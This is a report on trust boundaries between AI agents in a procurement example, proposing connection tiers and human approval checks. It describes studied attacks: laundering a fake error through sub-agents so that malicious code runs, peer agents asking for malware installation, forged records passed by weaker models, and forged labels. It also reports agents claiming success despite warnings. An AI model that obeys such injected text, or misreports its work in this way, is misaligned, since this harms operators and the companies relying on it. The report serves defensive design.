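# Trust boundaries between AI agents: how much to check, and when a human must approve

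## What a trust boundary between agents is

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as payment systems, databases or other agents, to carry out a task. Companies began with single agents for internal jobs and then built groups of them. Grannis (2026) of Google Cloud, which sells agent software, reports in *Your agents are leaving the building* that companies' agents already work with their suppliers' and partners' agents.

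A trust boundary is a point where the receiver must check a message or request because the sender is under someone else's control or follows different rules. For example, there is a trust boundary between a manufacturer's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent, because the manufacturer did not build the sales agent, cannot read its instructions and does not share the supplier's interests.

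That manufacturer and the rest of this example are invented. The manufacturer's purchasing agent is buying a batch of machined pump housings for EUR 40,000 and deals with four other agents. A planning agent, which the same team runs, tells it what the factory needs and when. The finance department's payment agent releases the money. The supplier's sales agent quotes prices and confirms orders. An agent on a restricted network holds the export-controlled drawings that specify the housings.

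### Agents and delegation

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, lists the parts of an agent as a language model, tools, outside data sources, memory and a planning workflow. Some agents also create sub-agents for parts of a job. The model itself only produces text. When that text contains a tool call, such as placing an order, the surrounding software passes the call to the tool, which carries it out. A proposed action is one in the model's output, and a committed action is one the tool has carried out. The system can check an action after the model proposes it and before the tool commits it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses this distinction to argue that no security violation has occurred if the system blocks a forbidden action before the tool executes it, whatever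 the model proposed.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as transferring authority and responsibility along with a task. An orchestrator agent may delegate a sub-task to a sub-agent, or two agents of equal standing may delegate work to each other.

A delegation chain is the sequence of agents through which a task and its permissions pass. In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), the chain starts with a person, who delegates authority to an agent, which may pass part of it to another agent. The person can limit the grant by condition (only within the EU, say), by expiry date, by the number of further handovers, or by requiring several principals to agree. A principal is the person, organisation or credential holder in whose name an action is taken. Saltzer and Schroeder call it the unit of accountability in *The Protection of Information in Computer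 Systems*. In the example, the head of purchasing might let the purchasing agent spend up to EUR 50,000 with approved suppliers until the end of the month. The purchasing agent then asks the payment agent to settle one invoice.

Tomašev and colleagues use a term from organisation theory, the "zone of indifference", to describe a weakness in long chains of agents. The zone is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. Current models comply with most requests that don't trigger a safety rule, so a small misreading by agent A can pass through B to C without either agent questioning it. The argument relies on an analogy with human organisations, not on measurements, but the mechanism is plausible and doesn't require an attacker.

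### Why the model cannot hold the boundary itself

A language model receives the operator's rules, the user's task, a supplier's quotation and other agents' messages as one stream of tokens, the word fragments that it reads and writes. It therefore can't distinguish their sources as reliably as an employee, who knows that a supplier's letter did not come from the boss.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the consequence by comparison with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and a poorly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance so the database treats whatever the visitor typed only as data. A language model has no such separation between commands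 and data, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far.

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, a price quote from the supplier might include a line in white type on a white page telling the purchasing agent to triple the quantity.

Developers label text to show a model who wrote each part. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such labels and delimiters as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. One reason, which Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, is that models infer the speaker largely from how the text sounds, even when the label contradicts it.

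Messages between agents make the problem even harder. An agent can in principle ignore every instruction on a web page, because the page has no authority over it. But a message from another agent is often supposed to contain a request, so filtering out all instructions would defeat the purpose of connecting the agents. The receiving side has to decide which instructions to follow, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a deterministic mechanism should make that decision, rather than the model's own judgement.

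Models have become much harder to fool with prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a mid-2026 model, failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 percent for the earlier Opus 4.8. Yet *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

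These two assessments are compatible. If 2 percent of attacks succeed, most casual attempts will fail, but someone who can write to a purchasing inbox every day is not limited to 15 tries. The figures also describe one developer's model, and the manufacturer has no say in which model its supplier runs. So it seems right to use better models to reduce the number of successful attacks, but to put the boundary itself somewhere else. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts it in a "reference monitor", a component outside the model that compares every security-relevant request with a written policy and permits or rejects it. A tool gate does this for a single tool, using ordinary, non-AI code that refuses an action unless the required authorisation is present.

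### Confused deputies, least privilege and zero trust

Security engineers encountered misdirected authority long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, at the computer time-sharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive its debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

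This happened without any malfunction, because the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify to the operating system which one it was using for each file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user gives the compiler a token instead of a file name, and a user without access to the billing file has no token for it.

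A confused deputy is a program with legitimate powers that someone tricks into using them on behalf of a person who lacks them. A manufacturer's purchasing agent becomes one if a supplier who cannot change orders persuades it to change one. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a worse, hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on its outputs. Both are ordinary configuration choices. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

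David C thinks language models are a harder case than the compiler, because engineers can repair a classical confused deputy while a model stays "inherently confusable". The practical advice is to limit what a confused agent can do.

Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task requires. For example, the purchasing agent can create an order for pump housings but cannot edit the supplier's bank details. David C reports a stricter version from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges should drop, while it processes information from some party, to what that party would get. The purchasing agent would then read the supplier's quotation with no more power than the manufacturer would give the supplier. This is a good rule of thumb, but following it strictly means splitting the work, since an agent with only the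 supplier's powers cannot place the order. Least privilege also does not prevent misuse of the permissions that remain, so an agent allowed to place orders can still place a wrong one.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US standards agency NIST, states that "Network location alone does not imply trust." Under zero trust, the planning agent may run on the same company network as the purchasing agent, but the purchasing system still checks the planning agent's credentials and permissions for each request. The older practice was to guard the edge of the network and let everyone inside move around freely. The paper compares this to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area then counts as trusted. Zero trust shrinks that area by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to what it protects.

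Despite its name, zero trust does grant trust, one access decision at a time. Each decision determines who may reach which resource, but not whether a properly identified agent is telling the truth or whether anyone should do what it asks.

### Believing, obeying and granting access

When people say that one agent trusts another, they may mean that it believes the other's claims, that it obeys the other's requests, or that the other has access to its data and tools. An agent may deserve one of these kinds of trust without deserving the others.

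The purchasing agent can reasonably believe the prices quoted by the supplier's sales agent, because they are the supplier's own. It should not obey a request from the sales agent to send the money to a new account, and the sales agent does not need to see the manufacturer's stock levels. The planning agent is entitled to request 200 housings by March, but if it adds that the supplier has passed a quality audit, that claim is hearsay, because the quality department keeps those records. The payment agent needs to read the order to match it with the invoice, but this access gives it no say over which parts to buy.

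The meanings should be kept apart because each needs a different check. The receiving side has to compare a claim with an independent record, and it has to establish whether the principal behind a request has the authority to make it. Access requires a list of permissions that somebody maintains. Proof of identity helps with all three checks but is not enough for any of them. For example, a message can carry a valid signature from the real sales agent and still contain a false delivery date. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished authenticating a requester (verifying who it is) from authorising it (granting it access).

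Believing an agent and giving it access also fail in different ways. Another scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance begins when overloaded agents invent outputs and downstream agents accept them as true. A permission list would not catch this misplaced belief. Tomašev and colleagues recommend matching the trust in a delegate to its real capabilities. This works well for deciding whose analysis to believe but poorly for deciding how much access to grant, because a very capable agent under an attacker's control does more damage with the same permissions than a clumsy one.

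### The Model Context Protocol and A2A

Two widely used protocols carry messages of these kinds, and *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes how each works. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools. A client inside the AI application requests a list of the server's functions, then sends requests to use them, and the server runs the tool. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to one another. A client agent sends a task to a remote agent, which works on it and returns a result, called an "artifact". Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its identity, skills and login requirements, and that has security weaknesses of its own. Both protocols standardise the form of a message more than its meaning. *Beyond Message Passing*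 (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 agent protocols and found that most give little support for clarifying or verifying what a message means. In its example, an instruction to book a flight to Springfield arrives intact, but neither protocol provides a way to ask which Springfield. A well-formed A2A message is therefore not evidence that its claim is true or its request legitimate.

### Four tiers of connection

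Checking every message as if it came from a stranger would take a lot of time and resources, so it makes sense to sort connections by how much checking they need. The four tiers used here depend on who controls the other side and which security rules apply there.

| Tier | Far side of the connection | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same team | Planning agent |
| 2 | Another team in the organisation | Finance department's payment agent |
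| 3 | An agent that another organisation built or runs | Supplier's sales agent |
| 4 | Another security domain: systems and data under a different security policy | Agent on the restricted network with the drawings |

No standard defines these tiers, and their numbering is this report's own. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the relevant standards as immature in its guidance. Tomašev and colleagues divide agents by familiarity instead, distinguishing a sub-agent whose capabilities the delegating agent fully knows, an agent with which it has established trust, and one it has never worked with. Familiarity helps predict the quality of an agent's work, but control seems a better guide for security, because the supplier can replace the model behind its sales agent overnight, even if the manufacturer has dealt with that agent for years.

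Tier 4 differs from tier 3 in its policy and may not be more distant. The manufacturer itself may own the restricted network, with colleagues down the corridor running it. With the supplier, the purchasing team worries mostly about what comes in, such as a false invoice or a hidden instruction. With the drawings, it has to worry at least as much about what goes out, because copying a single dimension into an email to the supplier could breach export rules.

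The EUR 40,000 order involves all four tiers, and text passes between them. If the planning agent pastes a paragraph from the supplier's email into its request, that paragraph reaches the purchasing agent over a tier 1 connection, even though someone at another company wrote it.

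## What happens when agents trust each other by default

The supplier's pasted paragraph does little harm if the purchasing agent's side checks it on arrival. Many multi-agent systems have no such check, so the receiving agent trusts the message and acts on it. Since 2025 several research groups have attacked systems built this way, and the damage ranged from a wrong answer to an attacker taking control of the computer.

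### How an attacker's text becomes an order

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for running groups of agents. In a typical set-up, an orchestrator directs sub-agents that read files, browse the web or run code. The attacker could only write a file or web page that the user might ask the system to open, and controlled none of the agents.

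The simplest version of the attack goes like this:

1. The user asks the system to show what is in a file, and the orchestrator passes the job to the file-reading agent.
2. The file contains a false error message. It denies access and states that the only way to read the file is to run it as a program. Malicious code follows.
3. The file-reading agent reports the error to the orchestrator.
4. The orchestrator wants to finish the task, so it treats the error as a technical obstacle and tells the code-running agent to run the file.
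5. The code-running agent gets an order from its usual source of orders and carries it out. The attacker now has remote access to the machine.

The attacker's text gains authority at each handover. It starts in an untrusted file, the file-reading agent repeats it in a status report, and the orchestrator then issues it as an instruction. The file-reading agent's report is accurate, since the file does contain that message. Triedman and colleagues call this laundering and class it as a confused deputy problem, because the orchestrator trusts the sub-agent in a way it wouldn't trust the attacker. The attack is hard to prevent by design because orchestrators need status reports. A system that looks for another route when a step fails is also more useful than one that gives up, and the false error exploits this behavior.

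The same thing could happen to the pump housing order. Suppose the supplier's quotation carries a notice that the document will open only after the buyer updates the supplier's bank details. A sub-agent that reads attachments reports the obstacle, and the purchasing agent, which needs the quotation, asks the payment agent to make the change. The payment agent sees a request from purchasing, with nothing in it to show that the idea came from outside the company.

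In the main test by Triedman and colleagues, a web page led multi-agent systems to download a malicious file. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the systems ran the attacker's code in 58 to 90 percent of trials, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. Older prompt injections, which simply command the agent to do something, worked in at most 1 percent of trials. GPT-4o never carried out the malicious action when a user asked for it outright, but this did not protect the systems that used it from the web page attack.

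An agent's caution did not always help. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the coding agent to run it.

The success rate depended heavily on how the code was delivered. MetaGPT with GPT-4o ran the code in 90 percent of trials when it came through the web page but in only 8 percent when it came in a local file. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5, are also old by now. The experiment is better evidence of how the attack works than of how often it would succeed today.

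### Requests from a peer agent

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model will carry out a command from another agent that it would refuse from a user. They tried to make each model install malware in three ways. In the first, the command was in the user's prompt. In the second, it was hidden in a document that the agent retrieved from a knowledge base. In the third, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent, which had access to a terminal and could therefore run almost anything on the machine.

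The first version of the results, posted in July 2025, covered 17 models. The revised version covers 18 and reports tests of six malicious prompts on each model by each route.

| Route | First version: models that failed | Revised version: models that failed at least once in six attempts | Revised version: share of all attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 41.2% | 94.4% | about 75% |
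| Poisoned document | 52.9% | 83.3% | about 60% |
| Request from a peer agent | 82.4% | 100% | about 80% |

The older numbers still circulate, for example in the survey *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026). The newer figure of 100 percent also needs careful reading, because a model counts as vulnerable if a single attempt worked. The last column counts the individual attempts listed in the paper's appendix, and there the gap between the direct route and the peer route is much smaller than the first version suggested. One of the six prompts worked on 15 models directly but on only 9 when another agent passed it on.

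Some models show a much sharper contrast. Meta's Llama 4 refused all six direct attempts and all six poisoned documents, but ran the malware in four of six attempts when a peer agent asked. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave in to two direct attempts, one poisoned document and five peer requests. The effect seems real, and it is largest in models that are otherwise careful, because models that already comply with direct attempts have little room to get worse.

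The design makes it hard to say what caused the effect. According to the system prompt in the peer test, other agents would invoke the receiving agent "to complete specific operations". In the direct test, the prompt described requests from users, which might contain commands. Both prompts included an instruction to work securely, but the agent's role changed along with the sender. Lupinacci and colleagues therefore went too far when they argued, in the first version of their paper, that the set-up isolates trust between agents as the only relevant factor.

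When the receiving agent had a narrower tool that only checks whether a network address responds, the peer route stopped working on all three models tested. The agent picked out the address, which was all the tool needed, and dropped the rest. Direct prompts and poisoned documents still worked. When the tool was a file-search program with an option for running commands, the peer route worked again on all three models. A tool's name is therefore a poor guide to how much an attacker can do with it, and whoever sets up the agent has to check all of the tool's options.

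### Roles, topology and memory

The way a team of agents divides its work also changes what the team will do. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 arrangements on browser, desktop and coding tasks, mostly with GPT-4o. The attacker is a user who asks for something harmful, not a poisoned web page or a compromised agent. The experiment still bears on trust between agents, because the sub-agents take orders from an orchestrator and rarely see the original request.

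A single agent completed 10 percent of the harmful browser tasks. An orchestrator with one sub-agent to carry out its plan completed 5 percent, because the orchestrator refused more often at the planning stage. But when the orchestrator split the work between two specialists, the figure rose to 38 percent. A specialist told to fill in one field or click one button can't tell what the steps accomplish together. The same arrangement did slightly better than the single agent on harmless tasks (95 percent against 93), so a team that tests only for performance would have no reason to avoid it.

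Hagag and colleagues then varied the topology, meaning which agents can talk to which. In a star, every message goes through the orchestrator. In a chain, each agent hands its output to the next. In a mesh, any agent can delegate to any other. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed, with four specialists in each group.

| Arrangement | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
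| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

No topology is safest for every task. The mesh probably did well on browser tasks because each agent could see the whole goal and refuse it. The chain did worst on coding, where work passed from design to coding to review to testing. By the time a harmful request reached the later agents, it looked like an ordinary specification.

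Shared memory, which lets every agent see what the others have done, helped consistently in only one of the six combinations of task and topology that Hagag and colleagues tried. In the desktop mesh, it raised harmful completions from 13.6 to 18.2 percent, though that is a change from only six to eight of 44 tasks. A shared record can help an agent notice an attack, but it can also give the agents the information they need to complete one.

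### Newer models

The choice of model made at least as much difference as the arrangement. GPT-5.4 completed no more than 3 percent of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement and almost none of the coding ones, while the weaker Qwen3-VL rose from 9 percent alone to 40 percent with two specialists. Desktop tasks were the exception for GPT-5.4, which completed 11.4 percent alone and 15.9 percent when it delegated to a single sub-agent. That is five tasks against seven, so chance could explain the difference.

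This suggests that better models have largely fixed the problem for requests that are recognisably harmful. Forged records are harder to recognise, and Wang and Mannby (2026) tested them on two widely used coding products in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a Claude Opus 5 orchestrator delegated to sub-agents running the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol delegated to the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents had to answer questions about 180 invented facts from a store of files in which the attacker had planted forgeries. A careful reader could notice that each forgery was older than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

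Planted instructions failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried them, but forged records often worked if a weaker model read them first. One forgery was a note in which a supposed senior archivist said that others had misread the record. It succeeded against Opus 5 once in 180 trials when Opus read the files itself, and 20 times when it relied on Haiku. A set of five forged documents succeeded once without Haiku and 75 times with it. In Codex, the archivist's note never succeeded without delegation but succeeded 44 times with it. When the sub-agent was as strong as the orchestrator, the attacks worked at most once in 180 trials in either product.

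These are the best data so far on current products, but the set-up favours the attacker because Wang and Mannby removed the orchestrator's own file tools to force delegation in Claude Code, so it could not open the record and check. They report that the attack did not work in a code repository, where checking takes a single search.

Strong models can also be fooled when they read a document themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol, working alone, accepted a forged correction notice in 172 of 180 trials. When Wang and Mannby removed the two flaws from that notice, both products accepted it nearly every time, with or without a sub-agent. Delegation does harm when the weak model misses a forgery that the strong model would have caught. A stronger model doesn't help against a flawless forgery, so the system needs an independent record to check the document against.

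An orchestrator can also go wrong when it has good information. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators four sub-agents, one with a risky goal and three that served the user. They ran 1,890 tasks on 16 combinations of model and agent software. When another sub-agent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still followed the risky one 72 percent of the time on average. The figure was 49 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3, both running in the agent software OpenCode. When the orchestrator had to consult all four sub-agents, a safer answer was available in 84 percent of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25 percent.

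The 72 percent figure covers only the contested cases and is not a rate of harm. It tended to be highest in the systems that did the least damage overall. It does show that a second opinion achieves little if the orchestrator has no rule for settling disagreements.

In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that a pipeline's vulnerability lies in its architecture and that changing the model barely matters. They built a pipeline of ten agents, including a reviewer, a critic and a validator, and ran it with GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. They attacked it with planted text, false signals that a task was finished, and impostor agents, among other methods. The attacks succeeded in 61 to 86 percent of runs, and the pipeline recovered the right answer in at most 22 percent of cases, despite its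 three checking agents. Bappy and colleagues blamed the architecture because the three models did about equally badly.

That claim is stronger than the experiment supports. The experiment varied only the models, so it can't show how much a different architecture would help. Hagag and colleagues varied both the models and the architecture, and found that both mattered. The type of attack probably explains the disagreement. Hagag and colleagues used harmful requests, which safety training teaches a model to recognise. A message that a task is complete looks ordinary, so a model has no reason to refuse it. Bappy and colleagues also counted an attack as successful once the planted text had passed two handovers without a warning, which is an easier standard to meet than installing malware.

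The weakness has therefore shrunk for explicit commands but persists for false information. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent runs on a model from late 2026, it will probably ignore a hidden line telling it to triple the order, but it may well accept a forged price revision summarised by a cheap document-reading sub-agent. The improvement can't be reduced to a single number, because none of these newer experiments repeats the malware test of Lupinacci and colleagues.

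### Why agents believe each other

Lupinacci and colleagues suspect that training explains why models are less cautious with other agents than with people. Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests mostly with examples of human users, so the caution may not carry over to requests from other agents. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing two models whose training differs only in whether it includes examples of requests from agents.

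The nearest evidence comes from a control by Wang and Mannby, who delivered the same forged report, word for word, in two ways. Models adopted its claim in 102 of 120 trials when it arrived as a sub-agent's result, and in 18 of 39 when it arrived as a message from a peer. The way the report arrived clearly matters on its own. But the result doesn't fit the idea that models simply trust any fellow agent, since the peer's message convinced them less often. Models may put more trust in work they requested than in information a peer volunteers.

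Labels also affect which sub-agents an orchestrator uses. When Mao and colleagues swapped the labels that showed which sub-agents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's response almost three times as often. Hiding the labels was the most consistently helpful of the three defences they tried. This is easy to do, and an orchestrator loses little if it can judge sub-agents by their evidence.

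A second explanation is that a message loses its origin when an agent restates it. When Opus 5 read the five forged documents directly, it pointed out the missing reference line in all 180 trials. Haiku's reports mentioned the problem in only 96. The orchestrator adopted the false claim in 54 of the 84 trials where Haiku's report didn't mention the problem, compared with 21 of the 96 where it did. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds, which may explain this effect, since a summary puts a stranger's claim into the sub-agent's voice.

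The evidence for this is only a correlation, because Wang and Mannby did not control which reports included the warning. With the archivist's note, reports that kept the warning did not lead to clearly fewer errors. The 21 errors in 96 are also far more than the single error Opus 5 made when it read the documents itself. Passing the warning along seems to help, but an orchestrator that reads about a flaw in a report gives it less weight than one that finds the flaw itself.

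Receiving agents may also comply because their instructions give them no other job. An agent whose system prompt describes it as something other agents invoke to complete operations has little reason to check where an operation came from. No experiment here changed only that instruction. The narrow-tool test does not settle the question, because it changed what the agent could do without changing its willingness to comply. Testing the instruction would be easy, and it matters in practice because many teams write such prompts.

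A weaker model reading the evidence is the cause that the experiments isolate best. Wang and Mannby found almost no errors with a strong sub-agent and many with a weak one, and delegation caused no errors in either product when the files contained no forgeries. To save money, teams use cheap models to read long documents and expensive ones to make decisions, but an attacker's text comes in through documents from outside. For the pump housing order, it would make sense to let the cheap model read the factory's own stock reports and have the strong one read the supplier's quotation directly.

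## How to assign each connection a tier

Choosing which model should read the supplier's quotation requires asking who wrote it, and assigning tiers requires asking the same about every message an agent receives. Tiers apply to connections rather than agents because the purchasing agent has more to check in a message from the supplier than in one from its own team.

### The procedure

The team starts by listing its agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calls this list an agent register and derives it from the model inventories that banks already keep. The list should include agents that the team never meant to deal with. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that a system built for human suppliers or customers may now be dealing with an agent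 instead. The manufacturer should treat its purchasing inbox as a possible connection to an unknown agent, even if a sales clerk used to write the emails.

Next, the team lists every connection and its direction. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another, including a shared folder. They describe a 2025 public experiment, the AI Village, in which OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to find the list, created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them searched for it for four days while people told them it didn't exist. A register of messages alone would have missed the file. A two-way connection needs two entries because a question sent to the restricted network carries different risks from the drawing that comes back.

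For each sender, the team then records who built it, who runs it, whom it acts for and what untrusted material it reads. When it isn't obvious who runs an agent, the team can use the test in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) and check whether one authority can change the keys, policies, credentials and main records without anyone else's approval. By this test, a call to a vendor's software does not create a boundary by itself, but a department that controls its own keys and logs can be a separate domain within one company.

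Finally, the team assigns the tier. The most demanding boundary that the sender or its material crosses sets the tier for the connection. For the pump housing order, the register might look like this:

| Sender and receiver | Who built and runs the sender | Whom it acts for | Untrusted material it reads | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning to purchasing | Purchasing team | Head of purchasing | Supplier's emails | 1 for fixed fields, 3 for pasted text |
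| Purchasing to payment | Purchasing team | Head of purchasing | Supplier's quotations | 2 for fixed fields, 3 for pasted text |
| Sales to purchasing | Supplier | Supplier | Unknown | 3 |
| Purchasing to drawings | Purchasing team | Head of purchasing | Supplier's quotations | 4 |
| Drawings to purchasing | Engineering department | Head of engineering | None | 4 |

A fixed field holds one value of a predefined type, such as a part number or a quantity, and ordinary code can reject anything else. Distinguishing fixed fields from pasted text keeps the rule workable, as the second hard case below explains.

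### Hard cases

**A vendor's agent inside the buyer's systems.** An agent's builder is whoever writes its instructions and chooses its tools, not the developer of its language model. Most companies rent their model from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, so counting the developer as the builder would put nearly every connection in tier 3.

Suppose the finance department replaces its payment agent with a ready-made one from a software vendor and runs it on the manufacturer's own servers. Reid and colleagues treat a customer and its AI vendor as jointly deploying one agent, so the manufacturer would still govern the payment agent. That makes sense for accountability, because the manufacturer chose the agent and can remove it. For security, it matters more who can change the agent. A vendor that can send new instructions overnight has as much power over the agent as the supplier has over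 its sales agent, so the connection belongs in tier 3 wherever the agent runs. The case for tier 3 is weaker if the manufacturer holds the keys and approves every update. Under Li and Xia's test, the agent might then belong to the manufacturer's own domain, but tier 3 is still the safer starting point.

**A same-team agent that reads the open web.** When the planning agent repeats outside text, its request crosses the boundary between the manufacturer and whoever wrote that text, even if the agent has since moved on to another page. In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions for a bank transfer in the output of a tool on one web page, then removed the tool when the agent went to the next page. The attack success rate fell only from 80 to 70 percent, because the planted text was still in the agent's conversation history. Outside material should count toward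 the connection's tier for as long as it stays in the agent's context or memory.

A strict reading of this rule would put most internal connections in tier 3, since most business agents read something from outside. As a compromise, a request made only of fixed fields can keep its sender's tier, because a value such as a quantity of 200 can't contain a hidden instruction. But the supplier's email may still have led the planning agent to enter the wrong quantity, and the receiver needs an independent record to catch that. Splitting the agent into one part that reads the web and another that never does gives a cleaner separation but leaves more software to maintain.

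**One team in two security domains.** If the purchasing team ran the drawings agent itself, the connection would still be tier 4, because the export rules would still apply. A team that can see both networks could easily copy something from one to the other by mistake. An agent that a partner company runs on a classified network crosses both tier 3 and tier 4 boundaries, so it needs both sets of checks.

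### What the rule costs

Choosing the most demanding boundary slows some harmless requests. A planning agent that quotes one sentence from a supplier's delivery notice triggers the same checks as the supplier's own agent. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, lists slower workflows and more maintenance among the drawbacks of separating agents. The delays also give teams under deadline pressure a reason to describe a connection as simpler than it is, so someone outside the team should review the register.

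A high tier should not stop an agent from working. *Recursive Governance* (2026), which scores agents by risk, keeps the score separate from the decision to quarantine an agent, because merging the two would shut down every high-risk agent by design. Likewise, a Tier 3 connection requires the purchasing agent to check the supplier's messages, but blocking them is a separate decision that needs evidence of a problem.

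The tier also has to be set in ordinary code, where the model can't reinterpret it. Writing "this message comes from your own team" into a prompt may even do harm. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions along with wrong answers from seven supposed peers. Without group labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time. This rose to 16.7 percent when the peers were labeled as members of the model's own group and fell to 7.6 percent when they were labeled as members of another. The labels had this effect even when the groups were meaningless ones called Blue and Green. Asking the models to reason first removed most of the effect, and the increase was small to begin with, but a label that can sway a model's answers is a poor way to enforce a security rule.

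An attacker can also forge such labels. In one run by Mao and colleagues, an orchestrator gave a cleaning job to a sub-agent falsely labelled as belonging to the orchestrator's model family. The sub-agent ran a poisoned script that deleted every cache directory, and another sub-agent checked the script only afterwards.

### Why the consequence of the action matters too

A tier describes where a message comes from, not what will happen if the receiver acts on it. The planning agent's requests are tier 1 whether it asks to see last month's orders or to send EUR 40,000 of new ones.

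Several recent frameworks sort actions by whether someone can undo them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists twelve classes of action, from reading data to creating new agents. Judged by its actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads data is a lower risk in this scheme than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for someone to approve with one click. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) uses five levels: reading, drafting, reversible changes, external communication and irreversible commitments. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* explains that if an action is irreversible and could cause more harm than the company is willing to bear, neither detection nor an undo function is enough, so the control has to come before the action.

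The table below proposes a minimum check for each combination of the four tiers and three levels of consequence. Nobody has tested it. In every case, the receiving system first verifies the sender's identity and its permission to make that request, then adds the check in the cell. Each check includes those to its left. The examples in italics come from the pump housing order.

| | Read | Reversible change | Irreversible or external effect |
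|---|---|---|---|
| **Tier 1: same team** | Log the request. *The planning agent looks up open orders.* | Enforce limits in code and keep an undo record. *The planning agent raises a draft order from 180 to 200 housings.* | Compare the action with the original user's request. A person approves above a set limit. *The planning agent asks for the order to go to the supplier.* |
| **Tier 2: another team** | Confirm that the task needs the data. *The payment agent opens the order to match an invoice.* | Apply the receiving department's own rules. *The purchasing agent asks to schedule a payment.* | Match the request with records that the sender can't edit. A person approves above a set limit. *The purchasing agent asks for the release of EUR 40,000.* |
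| **Tier 3: another organisation** | Share only what a list for that partner allows. *The sales agent asks for the status of its order.* | Hold the change as a draft until an internal record or rule supports it. *The sales agent proposes a later delivery date.* | Confirm through a contact already on file. A person approves. *The sales agent asks for payment to a new bank account.* |
| **Tier 4: another security domain** | Release only items that the owner has cleared in advance. *The purchasing agent asks for the housing's outer diameter.* | Satisfy the rules of both domains. *The purchasing agent adds a query to the drawing's review queue.* | An authorised person in the owner's domain approves the exact content. *The purchasing agent asks to send a drawing to the supplier.* |

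Reading looks harmless in the first row but not in the last. Once a controlled dimension has left the restricted network, nobody can recover it, so a tier 4 read has an irreversible effect of its own. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* similarly recognizes that access to sensitive data can raise an agent's risk, although it leaves data theft through cyber attacks out of scope.

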